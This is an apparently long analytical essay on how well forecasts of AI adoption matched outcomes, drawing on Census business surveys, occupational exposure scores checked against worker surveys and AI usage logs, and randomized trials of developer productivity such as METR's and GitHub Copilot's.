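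The technology news site TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14 percent. It also reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Professional services and finance still underestimated their growth over the later period.

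The Census figures allow some further checks. The table takes these figures from Bonney and colleagues for early 2024, Allen for 2025, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) for the last two forecasts of 2025. The 2026 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

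| Forecast made | Use at the time | Expected use | Actual use six months later | Level error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | −0.9 |
| January 2025 | Under 9% | About 9% | About 9% | About zero |
| September 2025 | About 10% | About 14% | No figure in the same wording | Cannot be graded |
| December 2025 | About 18% | About 21% | 20.6–21.7% | Between −0.4 and +0.7 |
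| March 2026 | About 19% | At most 23% | 23.8% | At least +0.8 |

The 5.7 percent for fall 2024 is calculated from Allen's figures for the following year, when use rose by 3.9 points, or 68 percent. Businesses had expected their AI use to grow 22 percent between February and early fall 2024, but it grew about 6 percent. This supports the finding that adoption was slow at first.

Businesses found the timing of the later acceleration easier to predict, foreseeing it about six months ahead. Goldschlag notes that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025. If the period of faster-than-expected growth that Highfill and Samuels identify falls around then, businesses predicted when adoption would speed up but underestimated by how much.

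### Reconciling the quarterly and biweekly figures

The 14 percent growth is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's own biweekly figures for the same months. Bonney and colleagues report that AI use rose 46 percent, from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent at the end of February 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports 3.9 percent for late October and early November, and Goldschlag reports 4.6 percent for the beginning of 2024.

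Quarterly averaging explains part of the difference because it lowers the end point. If use rose steadily from 4.6 to 5.4 percent in January and February, it averaged about 5 percent, 35 percent above September's level. But growth of 14 percent would put use at only about 4.2 percent, a level the biweekly series had already passed by New Year.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how Highfill and Samuels built their national figures. They work at the industry level, and the Census Bureau leaves businesses that operate in several sectors out of its sector estimates. These businesses tend to be large, and large firms use AI more. Excluding the "do not know" answers would also change the figures. Whatever the cause, the expected growth of more than a quarter should be compared with the 14 percent, because both come from the same calculation. Comparing it with the 46 percent would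 wrongly suggest that businesses had been too cautious.

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 also differ, but by less. The seven biweekly readings average 20.4 percent, compared with Highfill and Samuels' figure of just over 21. This difference is nearly as large as the forecast error for that quarter, so the evidence supports calling the forecast close but not putting its error at exactly one point.

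### How large is an error of 2 points?

An average error of 2 percentage points would be large relative to actual use at the start of the series and small at the end. If 5 percent of businesses use AI, a forecast of 7 percent is 40 percent too high, while at 20 percent use, a forecast of 22 percent is only 10 percent too high. But a software company counting potential customers would be off by the same number of businesses in both cases, 2 percent of all employers.

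Businesses' forecasts also improved relative to a forecast of no change. Use rose by only about 2 points between September 2023 and September 2024, so a no-change forecast over any six months of that year would have been within about 2 points. In February 2024, it would have been off by 0.3 points, a third of businesses' own error. By December 2025 use was rising much faster, and a no-change forecast would have been about 3 points too low, while businesses' own forecast was off by less than 1 point.

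Single readings of the survey also move by more than a percentage point for no obvious reason. In early 2026 the national rate fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent in two weeks and was back at 18.9 percent a month later. A 2-point error at that level is only a little larger than this noise.

### The change of wording in November 2025

From November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" instead of in producing goods or services. The reported rate of AI use rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November. At the previous year's pace, it would have grown by less than 1 percentage point in those two months, so nearly all of the jump came from the change in the question.

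The September 2025 forecast shows why forecasts made under the old survey wording can't be reliably compared with use reported under the new wording. About 14 percent of businesses then expected to be using AI by March 2026, and about 19 percent reported using it that month, so the unadjusted forecast was 5 points too low. Reported use was about 1.8 times as high under the new wording, and multiplying the forecast by 1.8 gives 25 percent, 6 points too high. But the share expecting to use AI was only 1.5 times as high (21 percent, up from 14), and adjusting by that ratio gives 21 percent, 2 points too high. The data do not show which of these comparisons is right.

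Expected use probably rose less because many firms that planned to bring AI into production already used it elsewhere, so they counted as future users under the old question but as current users under the new one. The effect also differed by industry. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services (from about 23 to 33 percent of firms) and by 159 percent in manufacturing (from about 5 to 12 percent), so no single multiplier can convert the figures for both industries.

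For the same reason, the forecasts in Highfill and Samuels' series from the second and third quarters of 2025 can't be compared with an outcome measured using the same question wording. That leaves at most eight quarterly forecasts to check, and only the one from late 2025 used the new question.

A second change came with the survey that began on October 19, 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) notes that the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", following an executive order. The survey also gives new examples, such as generative SI for marketing or coding.

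The national rate dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new term and was 25.0 percent in the next, which covered October 19 to November 1. These changes are small compared with the jump in 2025. The share of "do not know" answers changed more clearly, from 10 to 11 percent at the end of 2025 to the 13.9 percent reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new term caused the rise, but if it confused some AI users, the 25.0 percent figure is too low. Businesses made the forecasts due from mid-October 2026 onward in answer to a question about AI, so the errors in those forecasts will include any effect of the new term.

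### Did businesses get better at forecasting?

Highfill and Samuels describe their result as a learning curve, in which businesses became better at judging where they could use AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adds that a longer series is needed to confirm this, and the figures since then cast some doubt on it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Reported use was higher, at 23.8 percent in September and 24.6 percent by October 4, before the second change of wording. The close match between expected and actual use in the second quarter of 2026 may therefore have occurred as use was overtaking expectations.

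The new question may also be easier to answer. A business can buy a subscription and start using AI somewhere within a day, whereas using AI to make what it sells may depend on a supplier, a budget and months of testing. Respondents could have become more accurate only because the Census Bureau had begun asking about a simpler decision.

Comparing each business's forecast with its later AI use would help to separate these explanations. National shares can match even when individual forecasts are wrong, because the errors can cancel out, and the published totals can't show how often this happens. A business that answers in one survey round answers again 24 weeks later, almost exactly when its forecast falls due. If the Census Bureau linked the two answers, it could report what share of the businesses that expected to start using AI did so, and what share started without expecting to. This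 check would cover only businesses that responded both times. If businesses are learning to forecast better, the first share should rise and the second should fall, whereas luck would leave both about the same.

Industry figures are the next best evidence, but they are noisy. In November 2025, education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected the share of firms using AI to rise by 5 to 6 points in six months. Professional services and finance, where more firms already used AI, expected a rise of about 3 points. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the industry figures at 1 to 3 points. If the forecast and the outcome each have a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has one of about 2.8, so a forecast error has to exceed roughly 5.5 points to be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in finance between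 December and May, when 33.9 percent of firms used AI. The underestimates in finance and professional services are therefore weak evidence that those industries were worse at forecasting.

### Large firms and depth of use

The national rate also barely reflects AI use at the largest employers. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If 10 more of every 100 such firms adopted AI, the national rate would rise by less than 0.1 points, although the share of workers at firms that use AI would rise by more than 5 points. In Willison's chart of the survey data, these firms' adoption rate was about 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October. A 10-point error in their forecasts would not have visibly changed the national comparison.

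*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The 22 percent that firms expected to reach within six months is also a share of firms, so it understates AI's likely reach among workers.

The forecasts omit depth of use. A firm could correctly predict that it would use AI in six months but be badly wrong about how much. In a supplement, the Bureau now asks which of 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service, use AI. It also asks about training and changes in workflow.

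Both questions may miss some AI use because, as Bonney and colleagues warn, firms, like workers, may not recognize AI built into their software. A business can't plan for a feature that its accounting software will add next spring, and it may not report it once it arrives. Such use could grow quickly without appearing in the expected or the actual figures.

### Official surveys in other countries

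Statistics Canada has also asked businesses about their plans, but its series has ended. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that in the final edition, published around the start of September 2026, planned AI use had more than doubled since 2024, while 52.7 percent of businesses had no plans to use AI. The remaining 47.3 percent do not necessarily all plan to use it, since some may not know. The doubling is also in plans, which can grow several times faster than use, as the American figures for 2024 show.

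A British government survey comes closer to measuring how deeply businesses use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI now, the percentage businesses expect to use it in future, and planned investment. Repeating the survey with the same questions would let researchers compare those expectations with the outcome. If a firm expected half its staff to use AI and only a tenth did, its forecast would count as a large miss, whereas in the American survey it would count as correct.

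## Worker surveys and usage logs against exposure scores

Business surveys count firms, so they show little about which workers use AI or for which parts of their jobs. For individual occupations, the closest thing to an early forecast is an *exposure score*, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The researchers who build these scores often say they are not predicting use, but others have treated the scores as predictions. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), researchers now use them to predict unemployment risk and direct policymakers' attention. By 2026, worker surveys and AI companies' usage logs were detailed enough to show whether people were using AI in the jobs with high scores.

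### Building an exposure score

The most influential exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, March 2023), which came out the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They started with O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They labeled a task E1 if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could do this by itself, E2 if that would take extra software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough.

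These labels give three scores for each occupation. The chatbot-only score, α, is the share of tasks labeled E1. The full score, ζ, is the share labeled E1 or E2. The middle score, β, counts E2 tasks at half weight, because somebody still has to invest in the software. Tasks that O*NET classes as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. For an invented event planner with five tasks, the calculation is:

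| Task | Weight | Label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write invitations and programs (core) | 2 | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check suppliers' bids against the budget (core) | 2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Negotiate with venues (core) | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer guests' emails (supplemental) | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrange the room (supplemental) | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 3 | 4 | 5 |
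| Score | | | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

By the middle score, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

A β of 0.5 does not mean that half of event planners will use AI, or that AI will assist half of their hours. If a planner spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week negotiating and arranging rooms, AI can help with at most the other 10. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 30 percent, the task counts as unexposed, however many people use AI for it. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when people would adopt AI, or distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

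They made one forecast about uptake, that adoption would be "highest and most immediate" where AI raises productivity considerably. This implies that people in high-scoring occupations should take up AI sooner than people in low-scoring ones, but it doesn't predict the level of adoption in either group.

### How much Americans use AI at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, checked the scores against a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed employed respondents the ten most important O*NET tasks for their occupation. Respondents marked the tasks they did, then those that generative AI regularly helped with. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

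The survey also tracks overall use, which Bick, Blandin and Deming publish as the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. In the third quarter of 2024, 33.3 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job. The share dipped to 31.0 percent in the next quarter and then rose every quarter, to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period. At that pace, the share of hours will reach 8 percent in the second half of 2027, the year for which LEAP's experts forecast that level.

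Most of the growth in AI-assisted work hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for their job had stayed flat since November 2024. Dividing assisted hours by the share of users gives a similar result, about 13 percent of each user's working time in late 2024 and 14 percent in spring 2026. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are also relying on AI more heavily, but there is little sign of this at work.

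Workers also report much smaller time savings than the 50 percent threshold that defines exposure. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI for 6.3 of every 100 hours worked, and it saved them another 2.2 hours. The assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, so the average saving was about 26 percent, roughly half the threshold. Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold that high partly because they guessed that real savings would be lower than their raters' estimates.

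### Ranking and level

The full score, ζ, has a correlation of 0.70 with the share of workers in each occupation who use AI for their job, and it explains about half of the variation between occupations. The correlation is 0.63 for β and only 0.21 for α. For comparison, occupations' adoption rates in November 2025 had a correlation of 0.80 with their rates in May 2026, so a score from 2023 ranked occupations almost as well as the same survey had six months earlier. (The comparison flatters the score a little, since Bick and colleagues pooled all four rounds to test it, and this reduces noise.)

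The weak result for α suggests that what ChatGPT could do by itself in early 2023 was a poor guide to who would use AI three years later, and that the raters' guesses about future software were more useful. But α may just be badly measured. The human raters' α labels correlated at only 0.22 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.65 for ζ, and a score that noisy can't predict much. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Felten and colleagues published an index that compares the abilities an occupation requires with those AI had already demonstrated. Its correlation with adoption is 0.73, slightly higher than that of any of the three scores.

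Use is much lower than the maximum exposure score would suggest if read as a forecast. Bick and colleagues fitted a line through the scores and adoption rates, and the highest adoption rates it predicted among the cases they list were 61 percent for occupations and about 28 percent for tasks. Several cases share these values, presumably because they have the maximum score. If so, about four in ten workers did not use AI at all even in occupations where raters thought it could halve the time on every task, and nearly three in four did not use it on a given fully exposed task.

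Workers used AI for roughly 20 percent of all their tasks in 2025–26, based on the midpoints of the bands in the source chart. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a chatbot alone could halve the time on about 15 percent of tasks, and a chatbot with added software on 47 to 56 percent. Actual use was slightly above the estimate for chatbots alone and less than half of the estimate that included software. The comparison is loose because people also use AI for tasks on which it saves them only a little time.

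Exposure scores predict individual behavior much less well. A worker's detailed occupation explains about 18 percent of the variation in who uses AI, and the occupation's ζ score explains 8 percent. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only about one in six.

### Europe and Korea

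Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that AI use also rose steeply with exposure in Europe, though overall use was much lower. The data come from face-to-face interviews with 36,644 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Twelve percent said they used AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

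Henseke scored occupations by applying the method of Eloundou and colleagues to the tasks in an OECD survey of adult skills, then sorted workers into five equal groups by score. AI adoption was 1.5 percent in the least exposed group and nearly 25 percent in the most exposed, so about three quarters of even the most exposed workers did not use AI.

Some of this gradient reflects who holds exposed jobs. Adoption was about 10 percentage points higher in occupations one standard deviation higher on the score, but the difference fell to 5 points after Henseke accounted for education, computer use, industry and workplace characteristics. The link between exposure and use was stronger among workers with degrees and among those with a say in how their workplace runs, but workplace size made no clear difference to it.

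*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025, in which 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work. Suh and Oh scored occupations for exposure by Felten's method, and adoption was again systematically higher in the more exposed ones. Professionals, managers and office staff used AI much more than service, sales and manual workers.

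### How definitions move the adoption rate

The reported Korean rate is roughly four times the European one, but much of the difference comes from the surveys' different years and questions. The table compares several definitions and includes a Gallup poll of more than 22,000 US workers reported by O'Brien and Sanders (2026) and two other European surveys that Henseke cites.

| Place and date | What counts as use | Rate |
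|---|---|---|
| US, second quarter of 2026 | Uses generative AI for job | 45.2% |
| US, second quarter of 2026 | Used it for work last week | 39.2% |
| US, fall 2025 (Gallup) | Uses AI daily in job | 12% |
| Korea, mid-2025 | Ever used generative AI for any purpose | 63.5% |
| Korea, mid-2025 | Ever used it for work | 51.8% |
| Korea, mid-2025 | Used it last week | 37.4% |
| 35 European countries, 2024 | Uses AI such as ChatGPT at work | 12% |
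| EU, 2024–25 | Used "AI-powered tools" for work in the past year | 30% |
| Europe, 2025 | Used generative AI for work in the past three months | About 15% of people aged 16–74 |

Korea's 51.8 percent is about 17 points higher than the 35.1 percent of American workers who said they used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2025, but the Korean figure includes people who tried AI once and stopped. The Korean figure for use in the previous week is only about 2 points higher than the American one. The gap in weekly use may be somewhat larger, because the American question does not specify a period and some people who said yes had probably not used AI that week.

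The 15 percent for Europe in 2025 is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and retired people. If 65 percent of them had jobs (an invented figure), the rate among workers would be about 23 percent. Differences in wording don't fully explain the gaps between the US and Europe, because *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) still found large ones in surveys from 2025 and 2026. The paper attributes an important part of them to differences in workers and firms, and also links adoption to whether employers encourage workers to use AI.

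Adoption rates are lowest when surveys count only daily use. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), 27 percent of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent had used it every workday. A forecast that a quarter of workers would be using it in late 2024 would have been close to the weekly rate but more than double the daily rate.

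### Evidence from usage logs

AI companies can measure use directly. For the Anthropic Economic Index reports, Claude classifies samples of anonymized conversations by the kind of work they involve. Anthropic reports that in the January 2025 data, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of jobs, and that pooling data across reports raised this share to 49 percent. The share stayed at about 49 percent when Anthropic (2026) added data from February 2026, because almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

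This measure resembles the "ever used" questions in surveys. A pooled figure can only rise as Anthropic adds data, and a task can appear in the logs even if few of the people who do it use Claude. The 49 percent therefore means that people have found uses for Claude in about half of all jobs, not that half of workers use it.

Use on Claude's website became less concentrated between November 2025 and February 2026, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business customers' API use as automation, where the customer hands over a task instead of working on it with Claude. The share was about 50 percent on the website.

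Occupations with heavy Claude use include computer programmers, market research analysts, financial analysts and software testers. According to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), these also have high exposure scores, so the logs broadly support the top of the exposure ranking. The logs are a weaker test of the rest, because an occupation may be missing from Claude's logs if its members use a competitor's product.

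Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. All five authors were OpenAI staff or paid contractors. They linked usage to job titles at 1,764 organizations, using about 17 million messages sent around six months after each organization signed up. They also classified 8.7 million messages from 973 of these organizations by task.

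ChatGPT Enterprise's token output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had adopted it by June 2025, output rose about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the growth. No measure in the US survey grew nearly as fast. New customers explain part of the difference, but longer answers also raise the token count without anyone spending more of the workday with AI.

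Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of active users at the average organization, executives 9 percent, and finance and marketing staff about 5 percent each. These shares can't show whether exposure predicted who would use ChatGPT, because the number of people each organization employs in each role is unknown. Technical staff would be overrepresented among users if they made up 5 percent of employees, but underrepresented if they made up 20 percent. Among US public companies of similar size and revenue per employee, those with more factories and equipment per worker were generally less likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, which does fit the exposure ranking.

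Workers in jobs with high adoption rates can still use AI relatively lightly. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their organization, while executives sent fewer than their colleagues. Yet in the US survey, about 80 percent of chief executives use AI for their job, one of the highest adoption rates.

### What logs and surveys miss

Each company's logs cover only its own products, and ChatGPT Enterprise data also leave out employees' personal accounts. Logs contain no information about people who never use AI, so they can't give an adoption rate on their own. A task's share of conversations is a poor substitute because some users have more conversations than others. Suppose 100 people draft contracts and 50 of them have one AI conversation a week about it, while another 100 people write software and 10 of them have five. Each task accounts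 for 50 conversations a week, but the adoption rate is 50 percent for drafting contracts and 10 percent for writing software.

Logs also seldom record the user's occupation. An economics professor who asks for help with data is doing research, but a program that reads only the conversation may classify it as data analysis, which O*NET does not list as a task for economics professors. Bick and colleagues argue that this is why more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations count as editing written material, though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Across tasks, the share of AI use in their survey has a correlation of 0.34 with the share in Claude's logs, and about 0.1 with the shares in logs from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The companies' logs are also weakly correlated with one another, at 0.08 for Claude's and Copilot's.

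Most logs also don't record the value of the work. When Suh and Oh asked Korean users about it, the users reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, but about half reported almost no change. The correlation between a worker's time savings and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as slack on the job, which would not appear in a log of their conversations.

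Surveys depend on what people know, remember and are willing to admit. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound, because many respondents won't count AI built into other software. Surveys may also miss some unapproved use, which logs from the employer's official account don't record. Hours of use are harder to estimate, since few people track how long they spend with a chatbot. An online panel may also attract people who are comfortable with technology. Bick and colleagues checked for this and found that their estimates of ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that sampled postal addresses at random.

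### Where use fell short of exposure and where it ran ahead

The table gives some of the largest gaps that Bick and colleagues found between actual adoption and the rate predicted from ζ. Each gap is a distance from the fitted line, so it shows which occupations ζ ranks too high or too low. The gaps average about zero by design, so they don't measure whether the overall level was too high.

| Occupation | Use AI for job | Predicted from exposure | Gap (points) |
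|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% | −46.4 |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% | −44.2 |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% | −30.9 |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% | −29.4 |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% | +27.3 |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | 57.3% | +28.1 |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% | +32.3 |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% | +41.2 |

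Use fell furthest short of predictions in clerical work. A medical secretary handles confidential records and follows set procedures, and usually can't decide alone to put a patient's file into a chatbot. Among individual tasks, use was also well below the prediction for prescribing treatments, ordering medical tests and checking documents for compliance. Eloundou and colleagues partly anticipated this, as their human and GPT-4 raters had trouble with tasks for which rules or norms call for human oversight, and with tasks that other technology already automates.

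The scores may also have been too high for some of these jobs. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* gives both data entry keyers and information security analysts lower scores than Eloundou and colleagues did. The survey results fit the lower score for data entry keyers, about a quarter of whom use AI, but not the one for security analysts, who have one of the highest adoption rates of any occupation. The lower score for security analysts could still be right, because they may use AI constantly without halving the time their tasks take.

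AI use exceeded what exposure scores predicted mostly among people who control how they do their own work, such as chief executives, security analysts and special education teachers planning lessons. The figure for construction equipment operators is less reliable. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate of 60 percent among 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 points. Selecting the occupations with the largest gaps also makes it more likely that their figures are off by chance.

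Whether AI helps with a task varies more by worker than by task. The task alone explains only about 11 percent of the variation, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues suggest that people who learn to use AI for one part of their job then apply it to others. They estimate that a 10-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI makes use on a given task 5 to 7 points more likely. If they are right, use in exposed clerical jobs could keep rising even if the models stopped improving, provided employers let clerks start using AI.

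## Experiments that recorded predictions first

The time savings that workers report in surveys are guesses. Someone who spent an hour on a report with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it, and nobody can check the answer. A *randomized controlled trial* provides a comparison by assigning AI to some tasks or people at random. The two groups should then be alike apart from luck, so the difference in their average times measures AI's effect on how long the work takes.

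Some researchers also ask participants beforehand how much time AI will save, and afterwards how much they think it saved. This gives predicted, believed and measured speed-ups for the same tasks in the same unit, so a gap between them can't be explained by the outdated baselines, changed survey questions and different accounting methods that complicated the comparisons in earlier sections.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

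METR ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

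Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the developer made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and reported how long each one took. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

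METR also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. It described the experiment to them in detail and paid them more for more accurate answers. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
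| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and after dozens of hours of work they had moved their estimate only 4 points toward the measured result. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although they were not predicting their own performance. Earlier trials may have misled the experts, since most had found large gains on simpler tasks.

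Comparing the average times directly would give a slowdown of 34 percent instead of 19 percent, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F*, where *T* is the actual time, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The slowdown is *e*^β − 1, so 19 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

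The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 2 to 39 percent slower. It therefore includes almost no slowdown, but not the speed-up that developers believed they had experienced. The sample of 16 people is small, and the interval widens somewhat after accounting for the chance that other developers would have behaved differently.

Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and they spent about 9 percent of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They also lost more time on tasks they already knew well. One said the AI behaved like a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change.

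Forecast and actual times still had a correlation of about 0.6, and AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. Like the exposure scores in the previous section, the forecasts were better at ranking tasks than at predicting the level.

These results apply to the AI tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

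### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks and paid $50 an hour, down from $150. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and called them an unreliable signal. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

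Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The 19 percent slowdown and the 18 percent speedup also come from different groups, since the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the 10 who returned.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

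Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 40 minutes each, so it reduces her total from 1,000 minutes to 760, or by 24 percent. If she leaves two of those four out of the experiment, the remaining eight tasks take 800 minutes by hand and 680 with AI, and the measured saving falls to 15 percent. If she leaves out all four, the measured saving falls to zero. The coin flip can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits.

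METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. They may also be too low because some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones left for comparison were unusually quick. But some developers said they had chosen tasks that suit AI, and time saved on those may be worth less than it seems. The lower pay probably made people less willing to work by hand, so rising confidence in AI is not the only reason for the refusals.

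METR is considering several new designs. It could assign whole developers to work with or without AI, which would stop them from withholding tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. It could give everyone the same task, but that would lose the realism that distinguished the first trial. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

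METR also uses questionnaires, which avoid the refusals but again rely on people's guesses. Respondents to its May 2026 survey thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, which METR suspects is because they knew about the gap between perceived and actual gains. Unless researchers also run an experiment, they will be able to check the 2027 forecast only against another self-report.

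### Copilot's 55 percent and the company experiments

The most famous figure for AI's effect on programmers comes from an older study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022. In the weeks before, the researchers hired 95 freelancers and randomly gave 45 of them access to it. Everyone had to write the same small web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned more money. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent (95 percent interval 21 to 89 percent). Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub and a third at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

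A 55.8 percent cut in time means that a programmer could do about 2.3 times as many such tasks in an hour, a gain of 126 percent. Peng and colleagues treat the cut as a 55.8 percent increase in productivity, which understates their result for this task. When asked afterwards how much Copilot had raised their productivity, participants said 35 percent on average. That was about 21 points too low if they meant time saved, and about 91 points too low if they meant extra output per hour.

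*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this underestimate with the overestimate in METR's trial. Participants using Copilot took 56 percent less time and those using AI in METR's trial took 19 percent more, but their own estimates were much closer together, at gains of 35 and 20 percent. Participants may have been reporting a general impression that AI helps a fair amount, regardless of what happened in the trial. The Copilot data support this, because the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35 percent on average.

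*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed later trials of Copilot in ordinary workplaces. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which developers got access first. The paper found that using Copilot raised the weekly number of *pull requests*, the units in which programmers submit finished work for review, by 26 percent. This is a weighted average, with about 64 percent of the weight on Microsoft's trial because its estimate was the most precise.

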